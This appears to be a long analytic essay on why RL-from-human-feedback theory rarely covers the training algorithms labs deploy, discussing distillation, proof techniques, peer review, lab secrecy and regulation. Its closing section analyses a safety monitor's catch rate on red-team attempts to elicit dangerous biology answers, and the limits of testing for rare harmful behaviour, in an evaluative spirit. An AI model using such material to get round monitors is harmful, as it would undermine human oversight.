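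Wang and colleagues then distilled mathematics specialists into Qwen3-8B. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on benchmarks similar to the training data, but on harder benchmarks they scored 8.6 percentage points below the model they had started from. The specialists had lost 11.4 points on those harder benchmarks. Part of that loss follows from how the benchmarks were sorted, since Wang and colleagues counted one as similar only if every specialist had kept more than 97% of the base model's score on it. A separate test with a stronger teacher, Qwen3-32B, is better evidence because that teacher generally outperformed the base model. The student reached 99% of its teacher's score on similar benchmarks but still lost 3.0 points on the harder ones.

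Students distilled from several teachers lost 11.2 points relative to the base model on the harder mathematics benchmarks, while models trained with reinforcement learning on the mixed data lost 15.7. This supports the decision to replace a mixed run with distillation, at least in these experiments. Using a stronger teacher and broader data together eliminated the loss.

Tasks that combine two teachers' skills were harder. Distilling one teacher for code and another for long documents improved the student on benchmarks for each skill, but the student stayed at about the base model's level on coding tasks with long inputs. Across three such combinations, students scored 18 to 24% below the best teacher. Even if distillation were perfect, a proof about each teacher's reward on its own domain wouldn't cover these tasks, because neither teacher trained on them.

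## Why theorists analyse other algorithms

Few of the guarantees described so far apply to algorithms that developers run. The best-supported explanation is that the main proof techniques need features that stay fixed. Publication dates show that theory also tends to arrive late. The claim that reviewers push theorists towards elaborate mathematics rests mostly on testimony. Limited computing power may explain why theorists test so little at scale, but it doesn't explain what they choose to prove.

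### What the proof techniques need

Proofs about exploration often use the elliptical potential lemma, which limits how often a learner can meet something unfamiliar. Du and colleagues call it the standard tool for analysing policy-based methods with exploration. It uses the matrix $\Sigma$ and the uncertainty $u$ from their PG-RLHF algorithm. Suppose that $\zeta = 1$ and that no feature vector is longer than 1. Each visit then multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma$ by $1+u$, and after $n$ visits with $d$ features the determinant is at most $(1+n/d)^d$. Taking logarithms gives

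$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(1+u_i) \;\le\; d\,\log\Big(1+\frac{n}{d}\Big)$$

With 4,096 features and a million visits, the right-hand side is about 22,500, so the average uncertainty is at most about 0.03. The learner's uncertainty must therefore be low on nearly all of its visits.

The inequality holds for any sequence of vectors, but a low $u$ implies an accurate reward estimate only if the same weights map features to rewards throughout training. Training a language model usually breaks this condition because each update changes the features.

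Theorists can also prove results about neural networks, but a common technique keeps the features almost fixed. It relies on a result that Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes in *Position*. An infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent learns like a linear model whose features stay at their initial values. Finite networks behave approximately this way early in training, but less so as their features change. Du and colleagues' neural version of PG-RLHF uses this technique.

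Counting gradient steps is hard for another reason. Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's parameters, even if every response has its own parameter, so a small gradient doesn't imply a good policy. Huang and colleagues explain that convergence proofs for REINFORCE therefore use inequalities of the form

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; c\,\cdot\,\max_{y}\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\,\cdot\,\|\nabla J(\pi)\|$$

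If the policy writes the best response a hundred times less often than before, the loss can be a hundred times as large for a gradient of the same length. Huang and colleagues use a strong penalty to control the ratio between the old and new probabilities. Their results account for computation only when the features are frozen, not for general networks.

This evidence is direct, because the assumptions appear in the theorems. But difficulty can't be the only reason theorists analyse other algorithms. Kakade and Langford proved a guarantee for policy updates in 2002, so theorists could have built on it when they began to study human feedback. Many of them were interested in a different problem, in which a learner starts with no knowledge and has to explore. Some guarantees for policy optimisation assume a uniform starting policy, whereas a pretrained language model is very far from uniform.

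### Theory arrives a year or two late

Some of the mismatch arose because the theory came before the application. Du and colleagues list three papers from 2020 and 2021 on human feedback in tabular MDPs. OpenAI published InstructGPT in March 2022, so those theorists could not have analysed its training.

Later theory usually followed the recipes. The table compares guarantees discussed in earlier sections with the recipes they address.

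| Method | Use by developers | Guarantee | Recipes around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on a learned reward | InstructGPT, March 2022 | PG-RLHF, 2024 | Meta trained Llama 3 without PPO, July 2024 |
| DPO | Llama 3, July 2024 | XPO, HyPO and χPO, 2024 | DPO began to disappear from leading recipes in early 2025 |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Stylised variants, November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 used GRPO only for specialists, April 2026 |
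| Kimi's squared loss | Kimi K1.5 and K2, 2025 | November 2026 | Kimi K3 ended with distillation, July 2026 |
| PPO's clipping, critic and repeated passes together | InstructGPT, March 2022 | 2026 | Llama 2 was the last listed recipe to name PPO, July 2023 |

These few papers are not a survey of the field. The theory of DPO appeared only about a year before leading developers stopped using the method, so they had little time to apply the theory.

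Most of the delay probably comes from finding a problem worth analysing and proving something about it, rather than from peer review. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a submission deadline in November 2026 and takes place seven months later, in June 2027. But it requires authors to post a preprint before the deadline, so other researchers can read a paper months before it is presented.

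A lag behind practice also doesn't explain theorists' choice of algorithm. Most of the theory that Du and colleagues reviewed in their 2024 paper still concerned value-based algorithms or fixed datasets, although developers had been using PPO for two years by then.

### What reviewers reward

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) use the economist Paul Romer's term "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they are related. A theorem can then lend authority to a claim it doesn't support. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks. Its convergence theorem is for convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem, and other researchers later found an error in the proof. Steinhardt also gives an example from one of his own papers,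 which included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm it proposed.

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that researchers add unnecessary mathematics because equations impress reviewers, though they label their account of the causes as speculation. When Lipton was early in his PhD, an experienced post-doc told him that one of his papers needed more equations. Their complaint is mainly about applied papers with decorative theorems, whereas most of the RLHF papers discussed here are theory papers that state their assumptions openly.

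Diaz-Rodriguez argues more broadly that theorems about idealised models rarely predict anything observable in real ones (the "transfer gap") and that reviewers of theory papers treat complexity as a sign of depth (the "complexity premium"). The paper illustrates these claims with a hypothetical study and imagined reviewer comments, but doesn't measure how often real reviewers behave this way.

Castro (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the field rewards researchers for high scores rather than for understanding why an algorithm works. Most of the paper's evidence comes from Atari games. Researchers define algorithms for MDPs, but the definition leaves open some details of how the software runs the games. For example, two popular libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while two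 others continue until the game is over. This difference can greatly change an algorithm's score, and a theorem about "the" MDP doesn't indicate which version it covers. Language model training has similar gaps. For example, a probability ratio can apply to a token or a whole response.

Peer review should discourage pure theory if reviewers care most about high scores, and encourage it if they care most about equations. Two studies of ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, provide some direct evidence.

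Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found that among 8,624 submissions to ICLR 2025, papers with more equations got higher contribution scores, as did papers with more tables. This fits the post-doc's advice, but it is only a correlation. They capped the count at ten equations per paper to limit errors in reading the files. Most theory papers have many more, so the result can't show whether reviewers prefer heavy mathematics to a moderate amount.

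*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports acceptance rates by topic. The table includes two theory-heavy topics and the average for ten fast-growing topics, most of them about language models.

| Topic | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 32.2% | 28.5% |
| Bandits | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| Gradient descent | 36.4% | 34.9% |
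| Ten fast-growing topics | 40.5% | 32.5% |

Over the two years, ICLR accepted 49 of 146 papers on bandits. At the conference's average rates it would have accepted 44, and chance could easily produce that difference. Gradient descent had a larger advantage, with 191 of 536 papers accepted against an expected 162, but that topic probably includes much practical work on optimisers. In 2025, the fast-growing topics did better than either. These figures don't suggest that reviewers punish theory, and they give little reason to think that a researcher would choose bandits over language models to improve the odds of acceptance.

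Neither study separates theorems about deployed algorithms from theorems about simplified ones, so the only evidence that peer review steers theorists towards simplified algorithms is testimony.

Hiring may be another reason. *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, a blog post by a recent PhD graduate (siddevic, 2026), describes a small group of researchers in learning theory who often seemed to apply the "same bag of tricks" to problems that differed only in a few parameters. It adds that new faculty in theory and machine learning typically had many papers and a few outstanding ones, so candidates needed quantity as well as quality. Under such pressure, extending a known proof is safer than spending years on features of deployed training that keep changing. The post is one person's impression of learning theory and algorithmic fairness rather than RLHF.

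### Who can test a theorem at scale

Diaz-Rodriguez also argues that large laboratories can have one team derive theorems and another run big experiments, while small groups have to choose between the two. Experiments in RLHF theory are small. Wu and colleagues simulated six actions, as did Kang, while Du and colleagues used 22 states and Huang and colleagues used 102 responses. One of the largest experiments, by Xie and colleagues, used a model with 8 billion parameters. By comparison, a developer such as DeepSeek trains more than ten large specialist models for a single release.

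Limited computing power is a weak explanation for the choice of algorithm, because a proof about GRPO takes no more computation than a proof about a tabular method. Two of the five researchers behind PG-RLHF listed Nvidia Research as an affiliation, and two of those behind the theory of coverage collapse work at Microsoft Research. These affiliations don't guarantee access to a large cluster, but they make a general hardware shortage a less likely reason for testing on toy problems.

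Many predictions can be tested without a cluster. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that theorists derive a "signature" from each idea, a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and look for it in the smallest experiment that could reveal it. Razin and colleagues did something similar for likelihood displacement, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and one prompt at a time. Predictions about long training runs or mixtures of many domains are harder to test this way, so developers have an advantage there.

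### When proofs become cheap

AI systems can now write many of these proofs, which could change what theorists choose to work on. In 2024, siddevic and co-authors posed an open problem at a learning theory conference. After a student emailed them a solution, they found that GPT 5.6 could solve the problem from a single prompt. Uriel Feige, a theoretical computer scientist, reports in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that works made almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, are becoming more frequent.

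STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out how the conference is responding for 2027 to its programme committee's worry that people can now make progress on important problems without understanding them. The committee had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions.

Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Authors' names and papers are public, and authors and reviewers may use AI. Every submission needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should cover the main ideas of the proofs and the relevance of the problem, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

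These rules give authors less reason to submit many small variations on a known theorem. siddevic expects such limits to lead senior researchers to submit fewer and larger papers. But the rules reward understanding, and an author can fully understand a theorem about tabular MDPs, so the rules do not favour theorems that describe deployed training. They also apply to only one conference, while Du and colleagues, for example, published at ICML, a machine learning conference.

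Proofs that take less work could still narrow the gap between theory and practice. Theorists could publish an analysis of a training recipe while developers still use it, and they could spend time on settings where the usual proof techniques fail. The rise in submissions shows that researchers are writing more papers, but not that they are choosing more realistic problems.

A faster prover also doesn't remove the need for good assumptions. A useful theorem about transformers needs assumptions that hold for real transformers and are strong enough to imply something. AI can quickly work out what follows from a proposed assumption, but someone still has to check whether the assumption holds for trained models.

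### What simplified theory has contributed

Simplification also lets theorists isolate the cause of a failure more cleanly than any experiment on a large model could. When a real training run stalls, the cause could be noise, a poor reward, shared parameters or a software fault. Huang and colleagues' example of coverage collapse excludes all four, and training still stalls, so the cause must be gradient ascent on the reward objective itself.

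Lower bounds can also reveal failures that ordinary monitoring would miss. A developer who watched only the average reward would not notice a coverage collapse until progress stopped, and one who watched only how well a reward model fits its comparisons would miss the failure in Zhu and colleagues' four-response example.

Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges that some theory is worth doing for its own sake, because it advances mathematics or neighbouring fields such as statistics. The paper also gives an example of a successful prediction from a simplified theory. In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent moves a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to some deep networks and observed that the margin in image classifiers kept growing after the training error reached zero.

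Theory has a more mixed record with language models. The organisers of STOC's 2026 workshop *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* concede that generative AI has advanced largely without drawing on the foundations developed in their field. Huang and colleagues likewise write that principled guidance for policy optimisation "remains limited". The table shows what became of the main theoretical ideas from earlier sections.

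| Theoretical idea | What happened |
|---|---|
| Small policy steps guarantee improvement (2002) | Led to TRPO and PPO; OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT |
| The KL-regularised optimum turns comparisons into a policy loss (DPO, 2023) | Meta and Ai2 adopted DPO |
| Similar responses cause displacement in DPO (2024) | Confirmed in the same paper's experiments |
| Low reward variance slows training (2025) | Supported by the same paper's experiments |
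| Pessimism protects against errors in the reward (2023, 2024) | χPO resisted overtraining in a small test; absent from the listed recipes |
| Optimism improves exploration (2024) | XPO's gain was within the noise; absent from the listed recipes |
| Nash learning handles disagreement better (2025) | Absent from the listed recipes |
| Reference resets prevent coverage collapse (2026) | Developers already reset references, for other reasons |

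Labs publish little about what they try, so this table may understate how much theory they use. Still, both clear successes were formulas that someone could turn into an algorithm. PPO's designers kept the idea of small steps but gave up the guarantee. DPO was derived from an identity, and Meta changed its loss in a way that invalidated the derivation. Moonshot's squared loss for Kimi K1.5 and K2 rearranges the same identity, and developers used it before anyone had proved that such a method converges. Theory has therefore influenced practice, but its guarantees have not carried over to the deployed algorithms.

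The explanation in the last row of the table came after the fact, but the same theory makes predictions that developers could test. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to occur in real training too, because their example is so simple. A developer who has saved checkpoints from a run with graded rewards could look for it by sampling many responses to the same prompts from each checkpoint.

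Huang and colleagues also suggest tuning the clip range and the KL penalty together, using a narrower range when the penalty is stronger. In their formula, raising the penalty coefficient β from the size of the largest reward to twice that size narrows the allowed probability ratios from 0.14–7.4 to 0.37–2.7. A small laboratory could compare joint tuning with the usual fixed range on a model of a few billion parameters.

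## What labs disclose, and how they choose algorithms

A theorist has to know what a deployed algorithm is to prove something about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed little about how they train their leading models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Nvidia and Ai2 publish much more, but even detailed reports can omit something a proof depends on, such as the reference policy.

### What the largest closed labs disclose

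OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022 named the algorithm, the reference policy and the number of prompts. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report mentioned RLHF but omitted further details of the training method, along with the architecture, the data and the computing power. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models. Two questions cover whether the company lists all stages of training and explains the objective of each. About half of the companies did, fewer than in earlier editions. The average total score also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 41, but Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. The questions about training methods stayed largely the same, so the decline on those questions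 is better evidence that companies disclose less.

A company can earn both points without naming an algorithm. The sample answer about objectives includes the statement that RLHF aligns a model's outputs with human preferences. This statement fits both PPO and GRPO, although the theorems about them differ. It also omits the reference policy and the penalty's strength.

OpenAI and Anthropic earned neither point. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the index, publishes the companies' answers. When asked to list the training stages of its o3 model, OpenAI pointed to a statement about "retracing the scaling path—this time in RL", according to CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. For Claude 4, CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a passage about "a variety of techniques", which include human feedback, the training of character traits, and Constitutional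 AI, Anthropic's method of training on written principles. According to CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google listed the kinds of data it used to post-train Gemini 2.5, such as "vetted instruction tuning data" and human preferences. The list does not explain how the model learned from that data.

| Detail | o3 | Claude 4 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages | No list | Some techniques, no full list | Specialists, then distillation |
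| Update algorithm | "Large-scale reinforcement learning" | Not named | GRPO for the specialists |
| Loss for the final model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Given as a formula |
| Reference policy in reinforcement learning | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not identified |

The answers about o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025. All three companies have since released newer models and may disclose more or less about them.

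### What the more open developers add

*DeepSeek-V4* states the final model's training objective, describing the model as "learning to optimize the reverse KL loss with teacher models". It also reports that the larger model was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of text, so outsiders can compare a theorem's requirements with the scale of real training.

In the earlier example, Huang and colleagues' bound for PPO-NoClip required 41 million responses without constants, and about $3\times10^{11}$ with some of the constants included. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one. If each response has 1,000 tokens, generating 41 million responses would take about 0.04% of the computation that DeepSeek used for pretraining, and generating $3\times10^{11}$ would take about three times as much as pretraining. An outsider can't do this calculation for o3 without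 guessing, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the amount of training data. Only five of the 13 companies in the index disclosed theirs.

In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert also quotes Nvidia's finding, from its report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, that teachers from very different training pipelines "cannot be effectively combined" by straightforward distillation. Nvidia suspects that a student tuned on different data writes text unfamiliar to the teacher, which makes the teacher's probabilities a poor guide. Hong and colleagues gave a similar explanation for failures in their experiments.

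The same report compares the student's score on each benchmark with its teacher's score and with its own score before distillation. A theorist could use these figures to test predictions of how much performance distillation loses. But Lambert couldn't "fully parse" the table, because the text doesn't make clear which checkpoint distillation started from. He would like Nvidia to release the teacher models so others can study the method. He also finds Chinese labs much more willing than others to share fine technical details.

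A lab can release a model's weights without disclosing how it trained the model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 and Alibaba 26, although both release their weights. IBM was the only company in the index to publish code that others could use to train its model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without the data, outsiders can't check whether the preference comparisons cover the responses that a theorem requires. The K2-Horizon models are more useful for this check because their training data are public.

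### Limits on publication at Google DeepMind

Researchers inside a company know its algorithms and could analyse them in public if their employer allowed it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), one researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely, including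 those with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made it look bad.

A six-month embargo matters because training recipes change quickly. DeepSeek replaced its mixed GRPO run with distillation less than five months after releasing DeepSeek-V3.2. Castro's paper from Google DeepMind shows that the restrictions don't stop all critical work, but its Atari experiments are less commercially sensitive than Gemini.

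### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic told the index that it withholds its training code, data and computing figures to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". The recent history of on-policy distillation gives this reason some support. Within about six months of Xiaomi's multi-teacher recipe, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Moonshot had all used the same approach. Some may have developed it independently, but they were all able to copy it.

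The safety argument for secrecy is that detailed methods could help others build dangerous models. This argument is stronger for data that teach dangerous skills than for the choice of reference policy. A developer could name its algorithm, its reference policy and the size of its penalty while keeping its data and code secret. Theorists could then rule out many guarantees. Competitors might gain less from this disclosure than developers fear, because even a complete recipe is hard to reuse. Lambert says he can't give projects useful advice on post-training unless he spends twenty hours a week on the details of their recipes.

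When labs keep their algorithms secret, theorists can only guess what the current ones are, and so they work on outdated ones. Publication alone doesn't solve this problem, because theory has also lagged well behind published methods such as GRPO.

*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wants the company to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in September that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie suggests that the companies start by publishing how much computation they use to train each model. In the 2025 index, only IBM and the enterprise software company Writer did so. Such figures would help theorists judge whether a developer had enough computation for the number of samples a theorem requires, but not whether the theorem describes the algorithm the developer uses.

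### What regulators can see

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, but not to publish them. The documentation must cover the training techniques, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimise. Developers must give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. Companies that build products on the model get separate documentation, which needn't describe the training method. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

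A regulator could therefore learn which algorithm a closed lab uses, while academic theorists could not. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models doesn't seem to have made training methods more public. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed it scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, but not their training algorithms.

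### How developers choose an algorithm

Developers give practical reasons for their choices, none of which depends on a proof. For example, Meta reported that DPO needed less compute and gave better results, developers using GRPO said that it saved memory, and DeepSeek said that full-vocabulary distillation was stable.

Existing software also affects which algorithm a lab chooses. Timbers explains that a lab with a working reinforcement learning system can add on-policy distillation by changing a few things in the part that updates the model. Labs may also accept harder training to meet the needs of the finished product. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, combined a reasoning mode and a direct-answer mode in one model. Lambert says that everyone who has done this found the training extremely difficult, but that developers need the combination to serve the model to users.

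Lambert and Timbers particularly emphasise how a lab organises its staff. A single team could carry out InstructGPT's three steps, whereas many teams can usefully work on specialist training at once. Lambert describes complicated post-training as "wrangling an org chart". He attributes the similarity between Ai2's recipes for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 largely to the fact that Ai2's organisation had also changed little. He concedes that this influence is never explicit in papers, so the explanation is an inference, though one made by two people who built such recipes.

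Dividing the work creates technical problems. According to Nvidia, its teachers and student had become too different because teams developed them in parallel. Nvidia got better results by distilling some teachers after others, so its recipe has two rounds. Microsoft's team avoided some of this complexity with a more conservative recipe for MAI-Thinking-1. Timbers approves of that caution, having seen several recipes fail because a team changed too many things at once.

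Timbers suspects that labs sometimes follow fashion instead of testing each component. By the time Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super, an earlier model than Ultra, most leading recipes had dropped a separate stage of RLHF. Nvidia kept one and reported large gains from it. Lambert still expects DPO to help teams building a first recipe with limited compute, though he jokes that people who use it "will be looked down upon".

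Developers can also reach opposite conclusions. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot and Zhipu both changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's responses are. As Timbers recalls, one reported that training should start with a high temperature and lower it, and the other reported the reverse. Each schedule may suit its own model, or the direction may matter little. A theory that predicted when each schedule works would help developers even without a guarantee about the final reward, and a small laboratory could test it.

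### Why open academic recipes diverged

Tülu 3's recipe was simpler than those of the largest labs in 2024, but Lambert thinks its results were fairly close to theirs. He argues that the same three stages no longer represent what those labs do for reasoning models, and especially for agents that use tools. The newer recipes need more teams, more training environments and much more reinforcement learning.

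Labs also differ in where their training text comes from. Ai2 tuned Olmo 3 largely on text written by other developers' models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek. That text is very different from what Olmo's base model would write, and Lambert hypothesizes that DPO helps smooth out the resulting faults. A lab that generates more of its tuning data with its own models has fewer such faults to correct, which could explain why DPO disappeared from the largest recipes but stayed in Ai2's.

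In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that the leading fully open reasoning projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers for distillation, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best.

This difference affects theorists because they can study open academic recipes in the most detail. A theorem about DPO after supervised tuning could help explain Olmo 3, but it would not apply to a student model distilled from ten specialist models. The largest K2-Horizon model is a partial exception, because it is both openly documented and built from specialists.

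### Tests and theorems in safety documents

In its answers to the index, OpenAI supported its claims about o3's risks with test results. For example, it tested a monitor that blocks dangerous answers about biology. The monitor caught 98.7% of cases and missed 4, which implies about 300 cases in total. If these had been a random sample of real dangerous requests, OpenAI could say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most about 3% of them, regardless of how the model or the monitor was trained. But the cases came from people deliberately trying to elicit dangerous answers, so they may not resemble what real users send.

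Tests of this kind become impractical for very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model does something harmful less than once in a million responses, a developer would need about three million independent tests with no failures. A guarantee about training could in principle cover cases that nobody tested. But most of the theorems discussed so far bound average reward or regret. These averages can hide rare harms, as in the earlier example of a student that misbehaves 10,000 times as often as its teacher.

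A developer citing a learning-theory guarantee in a system card or risk report would have to show that the guarantee applies to the actual training run. Readers could check this only if the developer also disclosed the algorithm, the reference policy, the size of the penalty and enough about the data to assess coverage.
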